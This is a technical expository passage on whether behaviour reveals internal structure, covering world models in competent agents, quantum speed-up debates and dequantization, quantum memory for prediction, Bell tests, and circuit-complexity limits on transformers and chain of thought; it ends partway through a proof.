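In a later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces between the bodies, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation.

A model much too small to store every route can therefore predict well on ordinary inputs without having a coherent map. The New York models must have compressed the streets somehow, but the result was not an accurate map, even though it was good enough for typical journeys.

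### Agents that must encode their environment

Detours caught the New York models out because they called for a kind of competence that ordinary routes did not. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment. They make these assumptions:

- The agent sees the complete state of its environment.
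- The environment is a Markov process, which means that the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action.
- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent is a policy, a rule that takes a goal and the situation so far and returns an action.
- For every goal in a large set, including goals with many steps, the agent's chance of success is at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible chance.

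Nobody has to open the agent up to extract the model. An experimenter gives it goals and watches what it chooses. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with some fixed probability p, which the experimenter wants to know. She offers the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

1. pull the left lever, then press the button 100 times and see the door open *at most* r times;
2. pull the right lever, then press the button 100 times and see the door open *more than* r times.

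The agent can't influence the door, so it can only choose the likelier alternative. The experimenter repeats the offer with r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and notes the value of r at which the agent switches from the right lever to the left.

If p is 0.7, the chance of at most 69 openings in 100 tries is 45 per cent, and the chance of more than 69 is 55 per cent. For r = 70, the chances are 54 and 46 per cent. An agent that always achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible chance must therefore pull the right-hand lever when r is 69 and the left-hand lever when r is 70. The experimenter divides the switching point, 70, by 100 and gets p = 0.70. Even an agent that achieves only half the best possible chance must switch between 68 and 72. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the experimenter can reconstruct all the environment's probabilities.

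With n presses, a standard inequality due to Chebyshev shows that the error in p is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ))).

The theorem's bound has essentially this form. The error shrinks as the goals get longer and as the agent gets better. For 100 presses and an agent that achieves half the best possible chance, the formula allows an error of 0.09, though the exact calculation above gives only 0.02. Long goals are essential because, with a single press, the agent's choice would reveal little more than whether the door opens more than half the time.

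Some of the assumptions are stronger than necessary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent sees only in part, and to agents that choose at random. Its proof also needs only goals made up of two different subgoals, so the agent can be less general than in the original proof.

### Is the model really inside the agent?

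The main objection is that information one can recover from a policy need not exist as a separate mechanism. The experimenter used only the agent's choices, and could have recovered p equally well from a table listing the correct lever for every r. Such a table would not contain the number 0.7 or any prediction of what the door will do. The experimenter turns the choices into probabilities. Richens and colleagues carefully write that the information needed to simulate the environment is "encoded in" the agent's policy.

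A size limit weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. A table covering every goal would be far too large for a rich environment, so a real agent must compress. One good way to compress would be to store the environment's probabilities and calculate from them. But an agent might instead mix facts about the environment with rules for acting, and have no component that someone could extract and run as a simulator.

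The word "model" adds to the confusion. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, including learned simulators and video generators. In the theorem, it means only an estimate of the probability of each next state.

The same ambiguity affected an older result, the good regulator theorem. A regulator keeps an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970), Roger Conant and Ross Ashby showed that the simplest of the best possible regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. They called this mapping from states to responses a model, so a thermostat that turns the heating on when a room is cold and off when it is warm can qualify without predicting anything. Harwood, who has written a generalisation of the theorem,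 calls it a toy model and expects it to be useless for most practical control problems.

Richens and colleagues prove much more than this, because their model does predict what will happen after each action. But their proof makes the demanding assumption that the agent meets the standard of competence for every goal in the set. A real system might do well at most goals and badly at the few that the experimenter needs. The New York models, for example, did well on ordinary journeys but badly on detours, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and their maps were wrong.

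### Does acting like an agent require being built like one?

Even an accurate model of the world would not show that a system plans. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* defines the *agent-structure problem* as the question of whether systems that behave like agents must also have the internal structure of an agent, which usually means some kind of search. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the foundations of agency, posed the question in 2019.

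*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) reports a small team's attempt to state that problem mathematically. Its working idea of an agent has three parts: a world model that learns from observations, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the world model to predict their results, and a representation of the agent's values for choosing among those results. Agent-like *behaviour* means reliably steering many different environments towards some target.

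The proposal then works by filtering:

1. Take a large class of policies, some built like agents and some not.
2. Run each policy in a wide range of environments and score how well it does.
3. Discard the policies that score too low.
4. Discard the policies whose descriptions are too long, which removes giant lookup tables.
5. Ask how much agent structure the remaining policies must have.

Ideally, a theorem would give the least amount of agent structure a network must contain, based on its size, how long it ran and how well it did. Harwood's result about tables infers something about structure from behaviour and a size limit, and he describes it as a very weak step in this direction.

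A length limit excludes lookup tables, but a short policy can also succeed without being an agent. In Altair's example of a maze without loops, the rule "stay against the left wall" always reaches the end without a world model or planning. The range of environments therefore has to be wide enough that such simple rules fail. The length limit also can't be so strict that it excludes real agents along with the tables.

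Altair says he does not have a theorem or even a conjecture, because most of the necessary terms are still undefined. The hardest to define is "degree of agent structure", which would require precise definitions of a planning module and of what it means for one thing to be a model of another. He hopes some version of the idea is true, but allows that a whole family of policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure, and he would find a proof of that equally exciting.

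## The view that a costly simulation does not show a costly process

A simulation can require far more resources than the system it reproduces, as the lookup table for parity showed. Physicists have argued about this difference for decades with quantum computers, because every known general method of simulating one on an ordinary computer takes exponentially more work than running it.

### Where was the number factored?

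In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast way for a quantum computer to factor whole numbers. His algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example:

1. Choose a smaller number that has no factor in common with 15, such as 7.
2. Divide the powers of 7 (1, 7, 49, 343 and so on) by 15 and look at the remainders. They are 1, 7, 4 and 13, and then the same four again, so the pattern has a period of 4.
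3. Take the remainder half a period in, which is 4. The numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15.

Finding the period is the only hard step for a large number. The quantum computer does this with *qubits*, the quantum counterpart of bits. Writing down the state of n qubits takes up to 2^n numbers, called amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. The algorithm puts the qubits into a *superposition* of all the exponents, in which every exponent has an amplitude. One run of operations then pairs each exponent with its remainder. Finally, the amplitudes interfere, as waves do, so that a measurement is likely to give a number from which the period can be calculated, but never the whole list of remainders.

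The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks this proves that there are many universes. *Does Shor's algorithm imply the existence of the multiverse?*, a question on an internet forum, quotes his book *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). When Shor's algorithm has factored a number using 10^500 times the resources that we can see, he asks, "where was the number factorized?" The visible universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so he concludes that most of the work happened elsewhere. In *It's a Much Bigger Thing Than It Looks*, an interview with Edge, he calls a quantum computer a much bigger object than the whole classical universe, because specifying its state would take much more information.

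The figure of 10^500 matches the number of exponents in the superposition for a 250-digit number. As Jozsa and Linden (2002) explain in *On the role of entanglement in quantum computational speed-up*, the algorithm's repeating state uses about twice as many qubits as the number has bits, so it can contain about (10^250)^2 terms. But a classical computer can factor a 250-digit number in far fewer than 10^500 steps. In 2020 a team used ordinary processors to factor RSA-250, a published challenge number of that length, in about 2,700 core-years, the work of 2,700 processor cores running for a year. So 10^500 is the number of steps required by one very poor method, going through all the terms one at a time.

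Deutsch could choose a number with many thousands of digits, which no known classical method could factor with the resources of the visible universe. His argument would then depend on the general principle that if simulating a process takes a huge amount of some resource, the process itself must have used that much.

### Steane's answer

The physicist Andrew Steane rejects that principle in *A quantum computer only needs one universe* (2000). He compares two ways to find a name in an alphabetical list. One is to read every name, and the other is to look at the middle name, discard the half of the list that cannot contain the right one, and repeat. With a million names, the second method rules out half a million with its first comparison. Steane concludes that we cannot measure how much computation a process performs by counting the steps that another method would have needed.

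He also argues that the usual notation exaggerates what a quantum computer does. Suppose a row of compass needles stores bits, with north for 0 and east for 1. A needle pointing north-east is then an equal mixture of 0 and 1. If 300 needles all point north-east, writing their joint state in terms of 0s and 1s takes a sum of 2^300 terms, about 2 × 10^90, although producing that state only requires turning 300 needles. The needles are useless as a quantum computer, but they show that an exponentially long formula can describe something small.

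He also argues that the two machines give different outputs. Measuring n qubits yields at most n ordinary bits of information. A classical simulation that calculates every amplitude yields exponentially more information about the final state, so it is not surprising that it requires more computing resources.

Steane explains the speed-up through *entanglement*. Particles are entangled when their joint state is more than a combination of separate states for each one. In Shor's algorithm, entanglement links each exponent to its remainder, so the computer can represent the relation between them without producing a list of remainders. The period is a property of that relation. The algorithm works only if the individual remainders leave no trace anywhere else, since a trace would prevent the interference. Steane says the computation happens in the region of space that the quantum computer occupies.

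The alphabetical list refutes Deutsch's general principle, but it does not prove that a quantum computer does little work. We can see exactly why one look at the list settles half a million cases, whereas the corresponding explanation for Shor's algorithm uses the amplitudes, which Deutsch takes to describe real computations in other universes.

Steane thinks one of his arguments alone rules out vast parallel computation. If a quantum computer did 2^n computations and needed most of them to be right, he would expect errors as small as 1/2^n to ruin the result. But the size of error it can tolerate shrinks only as a power of n. His argument seems weaker than he claims, because a small disturbance to one qubit affects all the terms in a similar way, so someone who believes in 2^n computations can predict the same tolerance from the same equations. Steane later said, according to Ball's 2014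 article *Questioning quantum speed*, that neither an experiment nor a mathematical proof can settle the matter.

Deutsch's point about information is easier to answer. Specifying an *arbitrary* state of many qubits takes an enormous amount of information, but the computer reaches its state from a simple starting point by a short list of operations, which specifies the state completely. Ball also reports a result by David Poulin and colleagues that a quantum system can reach only a tiny fraction of its possible states unless it has an astronomically long time.

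Shor's algorithm uses the same number of quantum operations whether there is one universe or many, so we can compare resources without settling that question. The resources a behaviour requires depend on which operations the machine can perform, such as quantum operations here or XOR gates in the parity example.

### Nobody has proved that factoring is hard

The challenge also assumes that a classical computer could not factor the number cheaply. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson complains about this: Aaronson, in *Better late than never*, says that Deutsch fails to mention that the speed-up of quantum computers is conjectural. Jozsa and Linden put the running time of Shor's algorithm for an n-digit number at less than about n³ steps. The best *known* classical algorithm takes a number of steps that grows roughly as

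exp(n^(1/3) (log n)^(2/3)).

The running time of the best known classical algorithm is an upper bound on what factoring requires of a classical machine, and theorists are far from proving strong lower bounds for general circuits. If someone found a fast classical method, the huge gap that Deutsch wants to explain would disappear, although nothing inside a quantum computer would have changed. It would be strange if the number of universes involved in the computation depended on which classical algorithms people had discovered.

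### Entanglement that is easy to simulate

Jozsa and Linden examine how far entanglement explains the speed-up. Suppose that at every step a quantum computer's qubits fall into groups of at most p, with no entanglement between groups. One can then write down each group's amplitudes separately. For 300 qubits in groups of three, this takes 100 × 8 = 800 amplitudes instead of 2^300. They prove that a classical computer can simulate any such algorithm efficiently, even if the groups change from step to step. For an exponential speed-up, the number of qubits entangled together must therefore keep growing with the size of the problem. (This applies to *pure* states, which have no randomness from noise. For noisy states the question was still open when they wrote.)

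It is not always obvious whether a state splits into groups. Their example is a superposition of 3, 6, 9 and 12, which in binary are 0011, 0110, 1001 and 1100. The third digit is always the opposite of the first, and the fourth the opposite of the second, but the two pairs vary independently, so the state splits into two groups of two qubits. The repeating states in Shor's algorithm look similar, but for large numbers they generally do not split into groups of any fixed size.

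Even a large amount of entanglement is not enough for a speed-up. The Gottesman–Knill theorem shows that a classical computer can efficiently simulate quantum computers restricted to a certain set of operations, although these operations can entangle any number of qubits. The classical computer stores a list of changes that would leave the state as it is, rather than the state's amplitudes. Take two qubits in an equal superposition of 00 and 11. Flipping both qubits leaves this state unchanged. So does reversing the sign of an amplitude once for every 1 in its string, because 11 has two 1s and the reversals cancel. No other state has both properties, so these two entries identify it. For n qubits, the list needs n entries of about 2n bits each, or around 180,000 bits in total for 300 qubits, and each permitted operation updates the list.

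Anyone who knew only the amplitude method would have concluded that these machines do an exponential amount of work. For this reason, Jozsa and Linden call it misleading to treat entanglement as the key resource. The list of amplitudes is short when entanglement is not widespread, but other descriptions of quantum states are short under other conditions, and a genuine exponential speed-up is possible only if none of them is short.

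The philosopher Michael Cuffaro thinks this underrates entanglement. In *On the Significance of the Gottesman-Knill Theorem* (2013), he distinguishes two meanings of the claim that entanglement is sufficient for a speed-up. The first is that any machine with entanglement will be faster, which the theorem refutes. The second is that entanglement is the only physical resource a faster machine needs, provided that the machine uses it well. The theorem does not refute this second claim, because the restricted operations may create entanglement without using it well.

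Cuffaro does not claim to have proved that entanglement is sufficient in this second sense. He points out that explaining why a classical computer cannot efficiently *simulate* a quantum computer would leave open whether the classical computer can solve the same problem another way. He also notes that the theorem is at least as much of a problem for Steane as for the believers in many universes he uses it against. It shows that counting amplitudes overstates the work, but also that entanglement alone does not explain a speed-up.

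### An exponential advantage that disappeared

The history of a quantum algorithm for recommending products shows how quickly a supposed gap between quantum and classical algorithms can close. A shop's data form a table with a row for each customer and a column for each product. If customers fall into a few types, the table is close to one of low rank, in which every row is a mixture of the same small number, k, of basic rows. According to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024), Kerenidis and Prakash presented a quantum algorithm for this problem in March 2016. Its running time grew with k but only with the logarithm of the table's size, whereas the best known classical algorithms took time proportional to the number of customers and products.

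Ewin Tang tried to prove that no classical algorithm could catch up with the quantum one, but in July 2018 published one that did. *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) starts from how the quantum computer gets its data. To load a row quickly, the quantum computer needs the squares of the ratings to be stored already in a tree of running totals, and the same tree helps a classical computer. Suppose a row contains the ratings 1, 2, 2 and 4.

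1. The squares are 1, 4, 4 and 16. The tree stores their total, 25, and the totals for the two halves, 5 and 20.
2. To draw a rating at random, the computer goes to the right half with probability 20/25.
3. There it picks the last rating with probability 16/20, so the overall chance of picking the 4 is 16/25, or 64 per cent.

With a million products, one draw takes about twenty steps. The draws favour large entries, so the computer can find the parts of the table that matter without reading the rest. Tang's algorithm uses these draws to build a short description of the low-rank table, then draws a recommendation from that description. Its running time also depends only on the logarithm of the table's size.

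The algorithm was too slow to be practical. One factor in its running time was k^12, which is a trillion when k is 10, and the method assumed that the shop knew a constant fraction of all its customers' preferences. But the algorithm proved that the quantum algorithm had no exponential advantage over classical computers with the same access to the data. The apparent advantage came from comparing a quantum computer that had the tree with classical algorithms that did not use it.

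A smaller gap does exist for related problems. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks such as drawing a random sample from the solution of a system of equations. Let ρ be a number that is roughly the square root of the table's effective rank. A quantum algorithm needs to consult the table about ρ times, while the best classical algorithms with Tang's kind of access need to consult it about ρ^4 times. For ρ = 10, that is about 10 times against 10,000, ignoring constants. The paper proves that in the worst case no classical algorithm can do much better.

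Such a proof is possible because it counts only how often an algorithm reads its data, not how much it calculates in between. The researchers say that an AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, discovered the main result and that they checked it themselves.

### How much a predictor must remember

Memory depends on the kind of machine in the same way. The Myhill–Nerode theorem counted the memory states that a device needs by grouping histories with the same possible continuations. For a random process, one can group histories that give the same *probabilities* for everything that may follow. Physicists call these groups causal states. The smallest classical predictor remembers only which causal state the process is in. If causal state j occurs with probability p_j, the average amount of information stored is

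C = −Σ p_j log₂ p_j,

the *statistical complexity* of the process.

Gu, Wiesner and colleagues (2011), in *Occam's Quantum Razor*, work this out for a coin in a box. At each step, a jolt turns the coin over with probability p, and an observer notes which side is up. Only the latest observation helps predict the next, so unless p is exactly 0.5, there are two causal states, heads and tails. Each occurs half the time, so the statistical complexity is 1 bit.

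But if p is close to 0.5, that bit is almost useless. With p = 0.4, the next observation is heads 60 per cent of the time after heads and 40 per cent after tails. The past then contains only 0.029 bits of information about the future. A classical predictor still has to store the whole bit, because the probabilities after heads and tails differ slightly.

A quantum predictor can store the two causal states as overlapping states of a qubit, which no measurement can reliably distinguish. The qubit keeps only as much of the difference between them as the predictions require. For this coin, Gu and colleagues give the qubit's information content as the entropy of the two probabilities 0.5 ± √(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.4 these are 0.990 and 0.010, which gives 0.081 bits.

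| Chance of turning over | Classical predictor (bits) | Quantum predictor (bits) | Information the past gives about the future (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.081 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a single coin the saving is only theoretical, since the predictor still needs one qubit. But a quantum model of 1,000 independent coins with p = 0.4 could compress its memory to roughly 81 qubits, while a classical model needs 1,000 bits. Gu and colleagues prove that a quantum model can store less whenever the best classical predictor stores more information than the past contains about the future.

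In the last row of the table, at exactly 0.5, the past is irrelevant, so prediction requires no memory and the classical figure jumps from 1 to 0. *Towards Quantifying Complexity with Quantum Mechanics* (2014) points out that the quantum figure changes smoothly. Even whether one process is more complex than another can therefore depend on whether a classical or a quantum machine has to predict them.

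### Neural networks with quantum-like states

Some random processes can be modelled with only one qubit of memory, but a classical model of the usual kind would need infinitely many states. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained ordinary neural networks to predict such processes and looked at how the networks stored information about earlier inputs.

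The idea came from earlier work on *belief states*. Suppose a machine with three states emits letters, and an ideal observer knows the machine's rules but cannot see its state. After each letter, the observer updates the probabilities of the three states. Since the probabilities add up to 1, one can draw them as a point in a triangle, and for some machines the possible points form a fractal. In 2024, Shai and colleagues found that transformers trained only to predict the next letter reproduce this fractal in their activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs.

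The new experiments included the Bloch Walk, a process that emits the symbols 0, 1, 2 and 3. One qubit can generate it, but no hidden machine with finitely many classical states can do so exactly. Here the observer's belief is a point on a disc, with coordinates x and z. At the centre, all four symbols are equally likely. With the experiments' settings, seeing a 0 moves the point from the centre to z = 0.27, which raises the chance of another 0 to 26.9 per cent and lowers the chance of a 1 to 23.1 per cent.

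Riechers and colleagues recorded a network's activations after many different sequences and looked for one linear formula that would turn them into the correct points on the disc. They then compared the angles between pairs of recovered points with the angles in theory, and R² was between 0.99 and 1, where 1 is a perfect fit. When they tried to recover the beliefs of a classical approximation that remembered only the last three symbols, R² was between 0.42 and 0.56. Untrained networks gave poor fits. The results were similar for transformers and for older designs that read one symbol at a time, and also for a process that no finite quantum system can generate exactly.

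None of this is evidence of quantum hardware, because predicting the Bloch Walk only requires tracking two numbers, x and z, which an ordinary computer can store and update. The paper's abstract says that no finite classical circuit could make these predictions, which is true only if they must be exact. The networks ran on finite classical circuits and rounded their numbers. The classical models that need infinitely many states are always in one of a fixed list of states, whereas a network's activations can vary almost continuously.

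The researchers make the same point about precision, and say that neural networks cannot replace quantum computers. Describing one qubit takes three numbers in general, while describing N qubits can take 4^N − 1, or about a million for ten qubits. They estimate that factoring the numbers used in today's encryption would need at least 4,000 error-corrected qubits, and that a network implementing the same circuit would need about 2^4001 neurons. They conclude that breaking the encryption will require quantum computers. But 2^4001 is the number of neurons needed to copy the quantum circuit amplitude by amplitude. It does not rule out a network that factors numbers in some other way, so their conclusion still depends on the conjecture that no fast classical method exists.

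### Imitating a neuron

People make a similar inference about brains. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, trained artificial networks to predict when a neuron from the outer layer of the brain would fire, given the signals arriving at its connections, and found that they needed five to eight layers. On this view, that result does not show that one neuron does as much computing as a deep network.

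The number of layers measures how hard it is for an artificial network to imitate a neuron, not how complex the neuron is. A neuron is a branching cell whose voltages change continuously, and the network has to reproduce its response with weighted sums and simple thresholds. Conversely, a person needs a great many neurons and several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers, but that does not make a pocket calculator as complex as a brain. The networks also imitated a detailed computer simulation of a neuron, not a living cell. And since the researchers found their networks by training, they may have missed a smaller one that works as well.

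One comparison in the study does give evidence about the neuron itself. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to imitate it. The method of imitation was much the same with and without the receptor, so the difference suggests that this receptor makes the cell's response considerably more complicated.

### When behaviour does certify a resource

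Behaviour can prove that a system has a certain resource if a theorem covers every system without it. The best-known examples are Bell tests, named after the physicist John Bell. In one version, two devices play a game as partners:

1. In each round, a referee sends each device a random bit.
2. Each device answers with a bit, without knowing what the other received.
3. If both received a 1, they win by giving different answers. Otherwise they win by giving the same answer.

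Devices that rely on instructions agreed beforehand can win at most 75 per cent of the time on average. To win in all three cases that call for the same answer, each device must give one fixed answer whatever it receives, and the two answers must match. They then lose when both receive a 1. Choosing among instructions at random doesn't help, since every set loses in at least one of the four cases. Devices that share entangled particles can win about 85 per cent of the time by measuring them in suitable directions. Devices without entanglement have less than a one in 400 million chance of winning at least 850 rounds out of 1,000.

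This conclusion depends on several assumptions. The devices must not communicate during a round, which experimenters can ensure by placing them so far apart that even light could not carry a message in time. If one device could send its bit to the other, they could win every round. The referee's bits must be unpredictable, or the devices could be set up in advance with the right answers. Experimenters must count every round, including unanswered ones, because the devices could otherwise skip rounds they would lose. Inferring entanglement from the absence of agreed instructions also assumes that quantum mechanics is correct.

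The game also illustrates Cuffaro's argument about wasted entanglement. The operations in the Gottesman–Knill theorem allow measurements in only three directions at right angles to each other. Two devices that share a pair of entangled qubits but measure only in those directions cannot beat 75 per cent. To reach 85 per cent, one must measure halfway between two of the directions. With more particles, the restricted operations can produce results that agreed instructions alone cannot match. In those cases, Cuffaro's argument relies on the idea that a classical computer competing with a quantum one is allowed to do things that would count as cheating in a test of nature, such as sending messages between its parts.

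A Bell test certifies entanglement but does not measure how much computation the devices do. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) propose a test for memory that they compare to a Bell test. A machine receives random pieces of a large dataset one at a time and cannot go back to earlier ones. It must estimate some property of the whole, such as the heat given off by part of an electrical network with N unknown currents. The researchers prove that a quantum computer can do this with memory that grows only as a power of log N. A classical machine whose memory grows as N^0.99 fails with the same amount of data, even with unlimited computing time. The proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture about computational complexity.

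They also estimate the reduction in memory on real data, including film reviews and gene activity in single cells. In numerical simulations, fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits matched classical algorithms that used 10,000 to a million times as many units of memory. A better classical algorithm could narrow that gap, as Tang's narrowed the quantum advantage for recommendations. The theorem doesn't depend on which classical algorithms are compared, but to apply it to a real machine, an observer would have to know how much memory the machine has and be sure that it isn't storing the data somewhere else.

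## The view that the architecture sets a ceiling on computation

A Bell test certifies entanglement because a theorem limits the correlations that any pair of unentangled devices can produce. Complexity theorists have proved similar limits on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass. These limits hold for every setting of the weights, so training cannot overcome them. On this view, a transformer that shows a behaviour beyond these limits must be getting extra steps from somewhere, most likely from a chain of thought.

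### One forward pass is a shallow circuit

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a longer input gives it more positions to process in parallel but no more layers. If a text grows from 100 tokens to 100,000, the total work grows at least a thousandfold, while the number of steps that must run in sequence barely changes.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this into a theorem. They make three assumptions about a transformer that reads n tokens:

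- the number of layers, d, stays the same however long the input is;
- every intermediate value takes up at most c log₂ n bits, for some constant c;
- the basic operations inside a layer need only about that much working memory.

Under these assumptions, a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can reproduce the transformer's output if its gates can check whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1. Everything the transformer can compute in one pass is therefore in TC0.

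The proof replaces most of the transformer with small lookup tables. Suppose that n is 1,024 and c is 2, so each value has at most 20 bits. A function of one such value has only 2^20 possible inputs, about a million, so a table can hold it. In general the table has n^c rows, which is polynomial in n. As a circuit, it needs only three layers of gates: NOT gates, an AND gate for each row and an OR gate for each output bit. A transformer layer then becomes five stages:

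1. Tables give the attention score for every pair of positions (depth 3).
2. Adders total the scores for each position (depth a).
3. Tables work out how much each position contributes to each other one (depth 3).
4. Adders sum these contributions (depth a).
5. Tables combine each sum with what the position already held (depth 3).

Gates that count can add n numbers in a constant number of rounds, so a does not depend on n. Reading the input takes another three rounds, so the whole circuit has depth 3 + (9 + 2a)d, which does not depend on n either.

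Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that one algorithm with very little memory can construct the circuits for all input lengths. Without this condition, the theorem would rule out much less, because non-uniform circuits can have the right answer built in for each length and so can solve some problems that no computer program can.

More precise arithmetic does not raise the ceiling. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proves that the result still holds if the number of bits grows as any power of n, so that a 1,000-token input could have million-bit numbers. But less precise arithmetic can lower the ceiling. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assume that each number has a fixed number of bits, as on real hardware, and that the network rounds after every addition. This limits how far the network can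 count. If it keeps three significant digits, it stops at 1,000, because 1,000 + 1 rounds back to 1,000. They prove that one pass of this network can solve only problems in AC0, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can solve without majority gates. Parity is not in AC0, so these transformers must fail at it once the strings are long enough.

### Problems believed to lie above the ceiling

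TC0 includes some problems that look difficult, such as division and multiplying together n numbers of n digits each. The problems thought to be outside it are those in which each step depends on the one before.

Five cups stand in a row, labelled A to E, and the task is to give their final order after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. Each instruction is a permutation of five objects, so carrying out the whole list means composing the permutations. The order of the instructions matters. Swapping the first two cups and then moving the first cup to the end turns ABCDE into BACDE and then ACDEB. Doing the same two things in the opposite order gives CBDEA.

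There are only 120 possible orders, so a person can carry out the instructions one at a time and remember only the current order. For 1,024 instructions, this takes 1,024 steps. A circuit can be faster. It combines neighbouring instructions into single rearrangements, using a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 rows, then keeps combining the results in pairs, as the parity tree does, and finishes after ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, and nobody knows how to do it in a constant number of rounds with a circuit of polynomial size.

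Parity is the same task with two cups, where each 1 in the string means "swap". It is easier because the order of the swaps doesn't matter, so counting them is enough. With three or four cups the order does matter, but a fixed number of counting stages can still solve the problem, though this method no longer works with five.

Most theorists believe that the five-cup problem is outside TC0, but they have not proved it. The table lists other problems that one forward pass cannot solve for all input lengths, along with the conjecture each claim depends on.

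| Problem | Conjecture required |
|---|---|
| Composing permutations of five objects | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Working out whether a formula such as "(0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1)" is true | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Finding out whether one-way streets lead from one place to another | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Finding out whether a set of simple if–then rules leads to a contradiction | TC0 ≠ P |
| Finding out whether any choice of values makes a logical formula true | TC0 ≠ NP |
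| Finding out whether any sequence of allowed actions, however long, reaches a goal | none |

NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with logarithmic depth and polynomial size. NL covers problems that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory if it is allowed to guess, and P covers those it can solve in polynomial time without guessing. Each class in the table contains the ones above it. The conjecture about NC1 is the strongest, because if it is true then so are the others. The claim about if–then rules could be true even if the claim about cups were false.

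The proof that Merrill and Sabharwal's circuits can't solve the last problem doesn't depend on a conjecture. The problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A computer can simulate the circuits with only a logarithmic amount, and theorists have proved that this is too little for some problems solvable with polynomial memory.

Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their limits apply to long enough inputs and to exact solutions. A transformer may solve any of these problems when n is small, or be right most of the time when n is large, so whether the limits affect the models that companies train is a separate question. Merrill and Sabharwal also suggest using transformers to test the conjectures. If a transformer learned to compose permutations and then composed much longer lists perfectly, this would hint that TC0 and NC1 are the same, but it would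 not prove it, because no finite test can cover every length.

### How writing raises the ceiling

A model that can write intermediate steps can easily track the cups by writing their order after each instruction. Each new line requires only the previous line, the next instruction and the table with 14,400 rows, so a single pass can produce it. After 1,024 lines, the model has done 1,024 steps in sequence, although no pass was any deeper than before.

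Li and colleagues generalise this to any circuit. The model writes the value of one gate at each step, using attention to retrieve that gate's inputs, so a chain of thought with T steps can reproduce a circuit with T gates. For the parity of 64 bits, the chain would consist of the outputs of 63 XOR gates. A different input length needs a different circuit, so it may also need different weights.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, use the same weights for every input length. Their transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one cell at a time. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. The next step depends on the symbol in the current cell, so attention must locate the machine's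 last visit to that cell.

Attention computes averages rather than sums, so the same cell can produce different values at different steps. If the machine is on cell 3 after 10 steps, its average move is 3/10, but if it is there again after 60 steps, the average is 3/60. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by pairing each average with 1 divided by the number of steps and rescaling the pair to a standard length. The pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/60, 1/60) point in the same direction as (3, 1), so rescaling makes them identical and attention can match them.

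With t written steps, a transformer can therefore do anything that a Turing machine can do in about t steps. In the other direction, a Turing machine can simulate the transformer in roughly t² + n² steps, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. These two results show what chains of different lengths can add:

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve |
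|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| About n | Any task that needs a fixed number of memory states, such as the five cups |
| About n² | Also the one-way streets |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific problem for which a logarithmic number of intermediate steps would help. Under Li and colleagues' assumption of fixed precision, a transformer that writes that many steps is still limited to AC0. Writing intermediate steps clearly expands what a transformer can compute only when the number of steps grows about as fast as the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that running a large model a polynomial number of times is probably impractical.

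The constructions also assume a slightly idealised transformer, for example one that divides its attention equally among the best matches and gives none to the rest. They prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. When Li and colleagues trained small transformers on permutations and other serial tasks, the transformers succeeded with only a few layers if they used a chain of thought, but otherwise needed many layers or failed altogether.

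It is also possible to prove that longer chains are more powerful without any unproved conjecture. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, show that there are always problems a transformer can solve with about n^1.1 written steps but not with about n. The same is true for n^1.01, or any other power above 1. The proof by contradiction goes as follows:

1. Suppose that n steps were enough for every problem that n^1.1 steps can solve.
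2. Take a problem that needs n^1.2 steps, and add blank symbols to the input until its length is N = n^1.09.
3. Compared with this longer input, n^1.2 steps is only about N^1.1. By the supposition, N steps are enough.
4. The model can write the blanks itself and then solve the padded problem, all in about n^1.09 steps. So n^1.1 steps were enough for the original problem.
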